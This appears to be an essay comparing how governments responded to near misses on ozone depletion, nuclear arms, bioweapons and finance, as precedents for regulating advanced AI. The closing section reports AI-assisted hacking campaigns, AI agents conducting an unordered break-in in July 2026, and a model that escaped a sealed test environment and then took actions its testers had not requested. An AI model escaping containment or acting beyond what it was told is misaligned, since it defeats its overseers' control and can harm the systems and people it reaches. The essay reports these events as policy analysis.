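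DuPont fought regulation of CFCs for more than a decade and dropped its opposition only when controls became likely and the evidence became very hard to dispute. The company certainly hoped to profit from the replacements. It was well placed to sell them, and some European officials suspected at the time that American firms already had them ready. It could also afford the change, since CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. But DuPont had the same prospects while it was fighting regulation, so they don't by themselves explain why it changed its position.

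The objection is stronger when it concerns governments' costs and benefits. In 1988 the EPA estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of nearly $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits depend on assumptions about the next two centuries, but even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, they would still exceed the costs. The EPA also estimated that the United States would gain well over $1 trillion even if no other country cut CFCs, so the government did not need to trust its rivals to cut theirs.

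People wanted cold food and working electronics in 1987, and CFCs were only a means to them. So the rule needs amending to say that a government can ban something people want badly if they can get the same benefit another way. In this case, the ban itself led companies to find the other way.

### Trade bans and money for poorer countries

A country that stayed out of the treaty could have kept making CFCs and taken over the market. The negotiators therefore required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling CFCs to them and to refuse their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, those outside lost more customers. South Korea, which exported many such products, joined in 1992. The economist Scott Barrett considers the threat of these trade restrictions one of the main reasons the treaty worked, and governments hardly ever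 had to carry it out.

Threats alone did not bring in China and India, which had huge home markets and hundreds of millions of people who did not yet own a refrigerator. Both refused to join until richer countries agreed in London to pay the extra cost of switching. The resulting Multilateral Fund started with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million available if China and India took part. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund still operates more than three decades after the ozone hole was front-page news. The Ozone Secretariat reports that members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million in unspent money carried over. Every country has now ratified the protocol.

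When a government breaks the rules, members have also preferred giving it money to punishing it. Russia missed the 1996 deadline and kept its CFC factories running. Donors paid to close the factories, which shut by the end of 2000.

### The illegal CFC-11

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, so somebody was making it illegally. The pattern of measurements pointed to eastern Asia.

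The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam manufacturers in China, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, mostly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government questioned the scale of the problem but sent inspectors to factories and shut down illegal producers. By 2019 worldwide emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes a year, close to their level before the rise.

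This is encouraging evidence about enforcement, because emissions fell within about a year of the discovery even though members never imposed sanctions on China. But the cheating had gone on for roughly five years before anyone reported it, and scientists could locate only part of it because few stations were close enough to the likely sources. They noticed it only because CFC-11 mixes throughout the global atmosphere, where no government can hide it.

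That advantage depends on people continuing to take measurements. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. At their November 2026 meeting, the protocol's members could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. They also discussed emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the protocol now controls. There is an unexplained gap between the emissions that countries report and the amount that scientists find in the air.

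### What AI has in common with CFCs

A couple of dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. Having so few companies to regulate makes a treaty easier to negotiate and enforce. In both cases, experts warned of a danger before anyone could see it. The ozone warning led to a ban in the largest market within four years, so governments do sometimes act on a theory. However, ozone scientists could narrow their disagreements by measuring the atmosphere, and by 1988 even DuPont accepted their findings. AI researchers still disagree about how large the danger is and which measurements would settle the question.

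AI has no cheap substitute of the kind that replaced CFCs. A refrigerator works just as well with another gas, but the general ability that makes an advanced AI system dangerous is also what its customers pay for. Companies might sell narrower systems instead, and a ban on general ones could push them to improve these, as the CFC ban did with refrigerants. But DuPont could give up a product that brought in 2% of its revenue, whereas advanced AI is the entire business of some developers. Governments also see advanced AI as a source of power over their rivals, so few believe they would gain by holding back alone.

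A treaty on AI would also lack a single quantity to limit. The Montreal Protocol could set each country's allowance in tonnes, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys, and scientists could check the total by measuring the chemicals in the air. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power used to train a model. Inspectors could count chips and look for large data centres. But while a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage in any year, developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a limit that was strict when governments agreed on it could be loose a few years later.

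## Nuclear arms control after the Cuban missile crisis

By 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear weapons, and neither would disarm while the other stayed armed. CFCs were different, because the United States expected to gain from giving them up even if no other country did. Governments that fear losing a race to build advanced AI are in a similar position to the superpowers, so how the superpowers behaved after the Cuban missile crisis is a better guide to AI than most of the usual precedents.

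### October 1962

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and his generals prepared an invasion. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy later told an aide that he had thought the odds of war were between one in three and even.

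Neither leader wanted a nuclear war, but neither fully controlled his own forces. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without asking Moscow. The same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One crew member recalled decades later that the captain ordered his men to ready the torpedo and that a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. Other witnesses doubted this account, but little except the officers' judgment could have prevented a launch. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that Soviet crews had custody of the nuclear weapons on their ships, and that these weapons did not yet have devices to block unauthorised use. Soviet troops in Cuba also had nearly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that Washington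 did not know about, and they might have used them against an invasion.

### The hotline and the test ban

During the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to negotiate through slow diplomatic channels. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) reports that the American government needed more than 12 hours to process one of Khrushchev's messages. The idea of a direct line predated the crisis. IEEE-USA InSight traces it to several people who had read *Red Alert*, a 1958 novel about an accidental nuclear war, and *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) notes that an early proposal in 1958 failed. After the crisis, the United States proposed a link in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the line went into service on 30 August 1963. The agreement to create it was the first arms control agreement between the two countries, and the crisis was its main cause.

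The hotline was also easy to agree on because it cost little and didn't require either side to give up weapons. The same is true of the dialogue on AI that the United States and China agreed to in 2026. The hotline has lasted, and Miller describes three upgrades since the original teletype machines. But it could carry threats as well as reassurance. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Soviet premier used it to warn President Johnson of a clash that could end in "a grave catastrophe", and Johnson responded by moving a fleet towards Syria.

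The crisis contributed less to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963. Public alarm about testing began in 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Formal talks opened in Geneva in 1958, and the three powers then stopped testing for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. They could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need, since instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain offered a narrower treaty that would still allow underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected it, then accepted much the same terms a year later.

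The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to compromise. Kennedy named a test ban as a priority in his letter to Khrushchev on the day the crisis ended, and in December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven, and the attempt at a complete ban failed again. Negotiators settled the narrower treaty in less than two weeks the following July, but by then Khrushchev had other reasons to sign. He had fallen out with China, which was working on its own bomb. In *A Constructed Peace*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg also sees the treaty as part of a wider settlement that kept nuclear weapons out of West German hands. The crisis may have brought the treaty forward by years or only by months.

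The treaty ended most radioactive fallout, though France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the open air. It did not slow the development of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea unanimously in December 1961, ten months before the crisis. The superpowers negotiated seriously only after China's first nuclear test in October 1964. The main obstacle was an American plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that NATO allies would run together, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to give West Germany the bomb. Once Johnson abandoned the plan, the two sides soon agreed on a text and opened the treaty for signature in July 1968.

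Kennedy's letter of 28 October 1962 also mentioned proliferation, so the crisis had some influence on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the treaty was signed nearly six years later, and China's first nuclear test, in 1964, was a more direct cause. The crisis mattered more in Latin America, where governments had just watched two outside powers almost start a nuclear war over Cuba. Brazil proposed a nuclear-free zone at the UN in autumn 1962, and in 1967 countries in the region signed a treaty to create one.

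Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five countries that had already tested a bomb promised not to help others get one. The other countries that joined promised not to build one, and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. In March 1963, Kennedy feared that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear powers. By 2025 there were nine. His figure was a warning as much as a forecast, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the treaty, but proliferation has been much slower than most officials of his time expected.

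### Two decades of more warheads

The five nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the arms race. The following table shows how many warheads the two largest, the United States and the Soviet Union, had. The American figures are official, while the Soviet ones are estimates by the independent analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
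|---|---|---|
| 1962 | about 25,500 | about 3,300 |
| 1967 | about 31,300 | about 8,300 |
| 1975 | about 27,500 | about 19,000 |
| 1986 | about 23,300 | about 40,000 |

The American nuclear stockpile peaked in 1967 and then shrank as the United States retired short-range weapons. But the number of warheads that could reach the Soviet Union kept rising until the 1980s, because the United States was also fitting its long-range missiles with several warheads each. A 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side but not the number of warheads.

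The crisis may even have made the arms race worse. A Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American negotiator soon afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. Khrushchev had backed down with about an eighth as many warheads as Kennedy, so a Soviet official could reasonably conclude that his country should build more. Bensinger feared that an AI warning shot might have the same effect. But the Soviet Union was already developing long-range missiles before the crisis, so the crisis explains at most part of the buildup. Podvig also describes a dispute between rival Soviet missile designers, each promoting a different strategy, which a government commission settled in the late 1960s.

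Large cuts began only with the treaties of 1987 and 1991, under Mikhail Gorbachev, a Soviet leader who wanted to end the Cold War. The world had about 12,000 warheads in 2025, down from more than 60,000. The treaties of the 1960s were binding and most have lasted, but the danger revealed by the crisis kept growing for another 25 years.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

The American system for detecting a missile attack was complicated and unreliable. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, lists five occasions in eight months when senior officers held an emergency conference about a possible attack. A rocket body falling out of orbit caused one, and a Soviet training launch that seemed to be heading for the United States caused another. Faults at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, caused the other three.

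On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning displays. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began changing the zeros in routine messages, and screens showed 2 and then 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. The fault recurred three days later during tests. In each case, officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed nothing unusual, and called off the alert.

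The best-known story about these alarms deserves some caution because sources disagree about its date. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning about 2,200 missiles and was a minute from waking the president when he learned that the warning was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) puts it in June 1980.

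NORAD fixed the specific faults by building a separate site for testing software and changing its messages so that computers could check them for errors. Before the November alarm, it had asked for a separate test computer but could not get the money. But Bowsher (1985), who ran the auditing office, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that "false events have not stopped". He put the cost of the repairs at more than $16 million. The Defense Department had promised to replace the ageing computers by 1987, but now said the new ones would not be ready before 1992.

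The diplomatic response went worse than the repairs. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Carter administration called his message inaccurate and unacceptable. According to the National Security Archive, Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply insulting. He wrote that such alarms were not rare and that officials had a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me", which is the reaction to near misses that worried Gwern.

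Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles and reported the alert as false. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that sunlight had reflected off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The next year the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same area from a different angle, and engineers later added filters to the system.

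Podvig gives good reasons to doubt that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, which his admirers often say he did. Several layers of command stood above Petrov, and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. The Soviet Union had considered and rejected launching on warning alone. This makes the episode less of a near miss than is commonly believed, though Petrov could not have known how his superiors would react. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Moscow kept the incident secret until the early 1990s, so it could lead to better satellites but not to public pressure for a treaty.

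### Was non-proliferation the harder task?

The nuclear record is evidence against Soares's argument only if slowing the spread of the bomb was harder than banning gain-of-function research. A commenter on Soares's post guessed that it was, given how strongly states would otherwise want the bomb.

Demand for the bomb was real but smaller than this suggests. Around 30 countries have explored nuclear weapons, and many, such as Sweden, gave up for their own reasons. The political scientist Jacques Hymans has argued that few national leaders have ever firmly wanted them. Limiting their spread was still very difficult. Inspectors have had to monitor civilian reactors in dozens of countries for half a century, and some of the governments that gave up the bomb had dangerous neighbours.

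Historical evidence supports the view that both superpowers opposed the spread of nuclear weapons and could coerce their allies. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on American protection, to end their nuclear weapons programmes. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted South Africa preparing a nuclear test site, and Moscow told Washington so that they could both apply pressure. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe this arrangement as collusion between the superpowers. It worked badly when a superpower had other priorities. For example, the United States tolerated Pakistan's programme in the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

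The participant who made this objection still agreed that non-proliferation was probably harder than a ban on gain-of-function research. That seems right, so the counterexample is valid. But non-proliferation was difficult because the strongest countries had to restrain others while keeping their own weapons, whereas a research ban requires governments to restrain their own scientists. In that respect, the ban is more like disarmament, at which the superpowers failed for decades.

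An AI agreement would need the United States and China to limit their own risky AI work as well as keep it from other countries. The first participant thought a striking warning shot would give both governments strong reasons to discourage such work. They might well agree to keep it from other countries, but the nuclear record gives much less reason to expect that they would limit themselves. A third participant recalled the first warning about nuclear weapons. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to alert President Roosevelt, and the United States built the bomb as fast as it could.

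### Yudkowsky's list of differences

Yudkowsky granted that controlling AI might be easier if only a few countries can make the necessary chips. He listed similar advantages in the nuclear case. Not every country can mine uranium. The centrifuges that enrich it for weapons remained a frontier technology, hard to build outside the most developed countries. The few great powers that dominated the world had no interest in further proliferation.

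He then described what makes AI worse. Nuclear bombs do not produce "streams of gold" until someone turns the flow up too high and ignites the atmosphere, at a threshold nobody can predict. He would be much more cheerful about a few great powers controlling advanced AI if three things were true:

- more powerful systems produced no more wealth than weaker ones;
- AI consisted entirely of hardware, with no software that people could keep making vastly more efficient;
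- the button that destroyed the world had a clear label.

The point about wealth is the most persuasive. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses something that costs money to keep, whereas one that stops improving its AI may lose a large part of its future economy. Nuclear technology can also be profitable, and governments dealt with this by letting countries build reactors under inspection. But an AI system, unlike a reactor, may become more useful as it becomes more dangerous.

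The difference between nuclear and AI hardware is smaller than Yudkowsky suggests. Centrifuges became easier to build, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Still, a country needs factories and years of work to use them, while anyone with enough chips can run a copied AI model at once. Generals in 1962 also knew exactly which weapons could destroy a city, and still came close to using them by accident, whereas an AI developer might not know which training run was the dangerous one.

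### Biological and chemical weapons

Kokotajlo suggested the ban on biological weapons as another example of sane government. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them in a country that already had nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibited countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons but did not provide for inspections.

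The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, joined it, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly voiced its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them, and the programme continued. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme's scale, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Members of the convention later spent years negotiating an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001.

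The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, does have inspectors, and in 2023 they confirmed that the last declared stockpile was gone. That is a substantial achievement, although Syria kept using chlorine as a weapon after it joined. The convention's success also fits Sandberg's rule about things nobody really wants, but the Soviet biological programme fits it less neatly. Nixon had decided biological weapons were nearly useless, while Soviet leaders wanted them enough to break a treaty they had helped write.

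## Financial regulation from Long-Term Capital Management to Silicon Valley Bank

The arms control treaties covered weapons that governments owned and that earned nobody much money. Finance is closer to AI in both respects. Private firms make large profits from products that change faster than the rules, they lobby hard, and they know far more about their own risks than their regulators do. The United States also had two near misses, in 1998 and in March 2008, before the disaster of September 2008, so we can compare what the government did after each.

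### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment partnership for wealthy people and institutions. The bond trader John Meriwether founded it in 1994, and two of his partners later won the Nobel Prize in economics. The fund bet that unusually large price gaps between similar securities would narrow. If corporate bonds seemed cheap compared with US government bonds, for example, it bought the corporate bonds and sold borrowed government bonds. Each bet earned little per dollar, so the fund borrowed heavily to multiply its gains. Fleming and Liu, in *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, give its returns as 43% in 1995 and 41% in 1996.

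In 1999 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the Treasury secretary and the heads of three financial regulators, published *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*. The report found that at the end of August 1998 the fund had more than $125 billion in assets, over 25 times its capital at the start of the year. At that ratio, a 4% fall in the value of the assets wipes out the owners' money. The fund also held derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. Their face value was more than $1.4 trillion, though face value greatly overstates what the parties can lose.

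On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors rushed into the safest bonds, and the price gaps that LTCM had bet on widened all at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, leaving it with $2.3 billion, and its positions were too large to sell quickly. More than 75 firms had lent to or traded with the fund, but each knew little about its positions beyond their own deals, and the partners' reputations had discouraged them from asking. Federal Reserve officials understood the size of the problem only when they visited the fund's offices on 20 September.

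William McDonough, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress that the losses of Long-Term Capital Management's creditors would not have justified his involvement (McDonough, 1998, *Statement by William J. McDonough*). He feared that the creditors would all sell at once and that some credit markets would stop working for a day or longer, which would make borrowing more expensive for ordinary businesses. He brought the main creditors together at the New York Fed, and on 23 September 1998 fourteen of them agreed to put about $3.6 billion into the fund in return for 90% of it. They used no public money and had recovered their investment by the end of 1999.

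In *Too Big to Fail*, the economist Kevin Dowd argued that the fund would have survived without the rescue and that the Federal Reserve exaggerated the danger. The first claim has some support, because a group led by Warren Buffett had offered to buy the fund that same morning, although the offer lapsed, reportedly for legal reasons. Nobody can test the second claim, but the panic ten years later makes McDonough's fear look reasonable.

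### The derivatives law of 2000

One regulator had asked about these contracts before LTCM got into trouble. On 7 May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures exchanges and was then headed by Brooksley Born, asked for public comment on whether privately negotiated derivatives needed rules on reporting, collateral and capital. It did not propose any rules. The same day, the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that they had "grave concerns" (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt 1998, *Joint Statement*).

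John Hawke, a Treasury under secretary, explained their objection to Congress that summer. The law required futures to trade on regulated exchanges, so if the CFTC treated swaps (agreements to exchange one stream of payments for another) as futures, a court might declare existing swaps illegal, and dealers would take their business abroad. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, a summary for members of Congress, notes that a plain reading of the law did seem to cover swaps and that a ruling against them could have voided trillions of dollars' worth. But Congress could have declared the contracts valid and still required firms to report them.

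A week after the rescue, Born told the House banking committee that LTCM should be a "wakeup call". In the same testimony, published by the CFTC (1998), she pointed out that Congress was about to bar her agency from writing new rules on swaps. The ban became law later that month and ran until March 1999.

The working group's first report, in April 1999, identified excessive borrowing as the main issue. It recommended more disclosure, more careful lending by banks, and more power for regulators to gather information about brokers' unregulated affiliates. It did not recommend limiting hedge funds' borrowing. American Banker's *Clinton Panel* quotes the group's warning that direct regulation could drive the funds offshore. The committee noted that banks had become stricter since the autumn, but added that "even painful lessons recede from memory with time". In October, Congress's auditors warned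 in *Long-Term Capital Management* that regulators were still examining firms one at a time and overlooking the links between industries.

A second report, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act*, came in November 1999, after Born had left office. The group unanimously recommended excluding most financial derivatives between sophisticated parties from the law that the CFTC enforces. Richard Lugar, one of the two committee chairmen who had requested the study, told a Senate hearing that they had done so after LTCM's near collapse and Born's hints that she might regulate on her own. The near miss therefore helped start the process that ended in deregulation.

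Congress took most of this advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act. Members introduced the final bill on 14 December 2000 and passed it six days later as part of a large spending package. The act put privately negotiated financial derivatives beyond the CFTC's reach if both parties were financial firms, large businesses or rich individuals. It also allowed clearing houses, which guarantee trades so that one dealer's failure does less damage to the others. But it did not require anyone to use them, and Jickling found that clearing houses had made little difference after two years.

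The CFTC had exempted most swaps since 1993, so the 2000 law changed less in practice than its critics sometimes suggest. But the agency could have withdrawn that exemption, and after the law passed, only Congress could bring these contracts under the agency's control. The face value of the market grew from $80 trillion at the end of 1998 to more than $600 trillion by mid-2008.

The warning had little effect because the rescue had worked, taxpayers had paid nothing, and the economy was booming. Officials who already trusted the market could take LTCM as evidence that large firms would deal with their own problems.

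### From Bear Stearns to Lehman Brothers

The investment bank Bear Stearns funded much of its business with repos, which are short-term loans, often overnight, secured by bonds and other securities. In March 2008 lenders lost confidence in the bank and refused to renew the loans, and it ran out of cash within days. The Federal Reserve lent $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy it. The Fed also began to lend directly to other investment banks. According to Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis The Endgame*, the Fed had not lent to firms outside the banking system since the Great Depression.

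Officials knew at once that Lehman Brothers was likely to be next. It relied on the same kind of loans and held large amounts of property debt that investors thought it had overvalued. The New York Fed put monitors inside the firm, and officials pressed it to raise money and find a buyer. By June, Lehman had issued $4 billion in new shares and $5.5 billion in long-term debt, according to the *Chronology of Selected Events Related to Lehman Brothers* (2010) compiled by the FCIC, the official inquiry into the crisis.

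Officials' own tests showed that this was not enough. PBS's *From Bear to Lehman* reports that in May officials calculated that Lehman would be $84 billion short of cash in a run like the one on Bear Stearns, and $15 billion short in a milder one. A test in June again found a gap of $15 billion. The SEC was formally in charge of Lehman, but its later chairman, Mary Schapiro, described its supervision programme as flawed and never properly staffed, according to Courthouse News. The Federal Reserve had the money but did not supervise the firm.

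They also knew very little about Lehman's derivatives. In August Patrick Parkinson, a senior Federal Reserve official, circulated a "gameplan" for the firm's failure, which depended on finding out who its trading partners were and what they would be owed. His colleagues hesitated to ask. The FCIC's *September 2008* describes their fear that requesting copies of Lehman's main agreements with its trading partners would send a "huge negative signal". Forming an industry group to advise them seemed less provocative, but one official thought that even this could "spook the market". A meeting with Lehman in mid-August caused a stir at the firm. Officials were still preparing a formal request on 5 September, ten days before Lehman filed for bankruptcy. Born had complained in 1998 that no federal agency received reports on these contracts. If firms had been reporting them routinely for a decade,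 officials would not have had to ask for them during a panic. Routine reporting by AI developers would have the same advantage.

The rescue of Bear Stearns also made it harder to arrange one for Lehman Brothers. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, recalled that Lehman's chief executive refused to consider less than $10 a share, because Bear's shareholders had received that much. Paulson's chief of staff wrote on 9 September that he could not stomach a bailout, partly because of how the press would treat it. Officials have since insisted that they had no legal way to save a firm that was probably insolvent. Critics dispute this, and in July the Treasury's chief lawyer had written that the Federal Reserve had "plenty of legal authority to provide liquidity".

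Six months is too short to pass a major law on investment banks, so it would be unfair to fault Congress for not doing so. It did pass an act in July on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies. The officials had more room to act. They made emergency loans available quickly, as governments later did with vaccines, but had no plan for a failure they had been discussing since the spring.

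### Dodd-Frank and Basel III

Lehman's bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 froze lending around the world. The next day the government had to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which could not meet its obligations on derivatives that insured mortgage debt. The United States lost almost nine million jobs in the recession. Gary Gensler had visited LTCM's offices in 1998 as a Treasury official, and by 2010 he was running Born's old agency. *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Gensler, 2010) concluded that derivatives had "played a central role" in the crisis. Bad mortgages and overnight borrowing would probably have caused a severe crisis even without them, but derivatives spread the losses and hid where they were.

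President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed. It required banks with more than $50 billion in assets to meet stricter standards, including regular tests of whether they could survive a recession. It gave regulators a way to wind down a failing financial company outside the ordinary bankruptcy courts. It also reversed much of the 2000 law on derivatives. Firms now had to report all privately negotiated derivatives to central databases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress*.

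In the same year, central bankers and regulators from the main economies agreed on new capital rules, known as Basel III. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The old rules required a bank to hold common equity, the safest form of capital, equal to only 2% of its risk-adjusted assets. Basel III raised this to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%. According to Federal Reserve figures, the ratio at the largest American banks rose from 5.5% at the beginning of 2009 to about 12.5% in early 2017.

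This was binding action aimed at a cause of the danger, and for several years it was close to adequate. Some economists would disagree. Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig have argued that banks should fund 20% to 30% of their total assets with equity, without any adjustment for risk, which is several times what Basel III requires.

### The 2018 law and Silicon Valley Bank

In May 2018, less than eight years after Dodd-Frank, Congress raised the threshold for automatic stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, with votes from both parties. Regional banks had lobbied for this for years, arguing with some justice that a bank with $60 billion in assets could not bring down the economy and should not have to follow rules written for JPMorgan. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, made this case to the Senate in 2015. The law let the Federal Reserve keep stricter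 rules for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, but the Fed relaxed many of them in 2019.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups, and its assets tripled from the end of 2019 to the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling some of them. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank. More than 90% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, but the government guaranteed all of them anyway to stop the run from spreading.

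In April 2023 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the Fed's part in Silicon Valley Bank's failure. He blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had been slow to see its weaknesses and to act on those they did see. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr concluded that the 2018 law, the 2019 rules and pressure on staff to be less assertive had all weakened supervision. His staff estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022.

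There are good reasons to doubt that the 2018 law was the main cause. Even if the bank had made up its 9% shortfall, it could not have paid out most of its deposits in two days. The older rules would have made it count losses on some of its bonds against its capital, but it held most of its bonds in an accounting category that those rules also exempted. The Federal Reserve's main stress test for 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall, so it would not have revealed the problem. Examiners already had the power to demand changes and did not use it in time. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators after whom Dodd-Frank is named, denied that the 2018 law was to blame, but he was not neutral, because he sat on the board of Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. Barr was not neutral either, since he wanted tighter rules and his predecessor had loosened them. The law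 probably made the failure somewhat more likely and the supervisors more timid, but a bank under the old rules could have failed in much the same way.

Silicon Valley Bank was closer to a near miss than to another Lehman, because the guarantee worked and no recession followed. In July 2023 regulators proposed raising capital requirements for large banks by about 16%. The banks prepared lawsuits and ran television advertisements against the proposal, and in September 2024 Barr offered to cut the increase for the largest banks to 9%. The regulators never adopted either version, and the officials who took over in 2025 began work on a milder one. Their first major change, which took effect in April 2026, loosened a limit on total borrowing by the biggest banks. It reduced the capital required at the banks' main subsidiaries by more than $200 billion, but the requirement for the parent companies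 fell by less than 2%.

The rules thus became looser after both near misses, LTCM and Silicon Valley Bank, though a change of president had much to do with it in the second case. The United States tightened its financial rules substantially only after Lehman, when millions of people had already lost their jobs. Those rules have lasted better than the events of 2018 and 2026 might suggest. Firms still report their derivatives, and the largest banks still have about twice as much capital relative to their risks as in early 2009.

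## Government responses to the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

AI systems have not yet caused a disaster on the scale of the 2008 financial crisis. But people have used them in a series of break-ins since 2025, and in July 2026 AI agents carried out one that nobody had ordered. Soares and Kokotajlo debated in 2022 what governments would do after events like these. By early December 2026, less than five months after the July attack, the US government had taken many visible steps, but Congress had passed no binding law on the danger.

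### Signals before July 2026

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. It believed the hackers worked for the Chinese state. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for the main decisions. Some security specialists doubted this because the company had published little that outsiders could check. In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli firm, reported that someone had used Claude to help break into several Mexican government agencies and steal a large number of taxpayer records. Some of the agencies said they had found no breach.

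Governments treated both cases much as they treat other hacking. A House committee held a hearing in December 2025. The same month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His administration had opposed those laws since well before the espionage report, so the order wasn't a reaction to it, but the report evidently didn't change the administration's position.

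The next signal came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected organisations would get access, so that they could repair their own systems first. In one test, an early version was asked to try to get out of a sealed-off environment. It succeeded, then did things the testers had not asked for. Officials took this more seriously, and American financial regulators discussed the model with the heads of large banks. In June, Trump signed an executive order that invited, but did not require, developers to share their most advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release.

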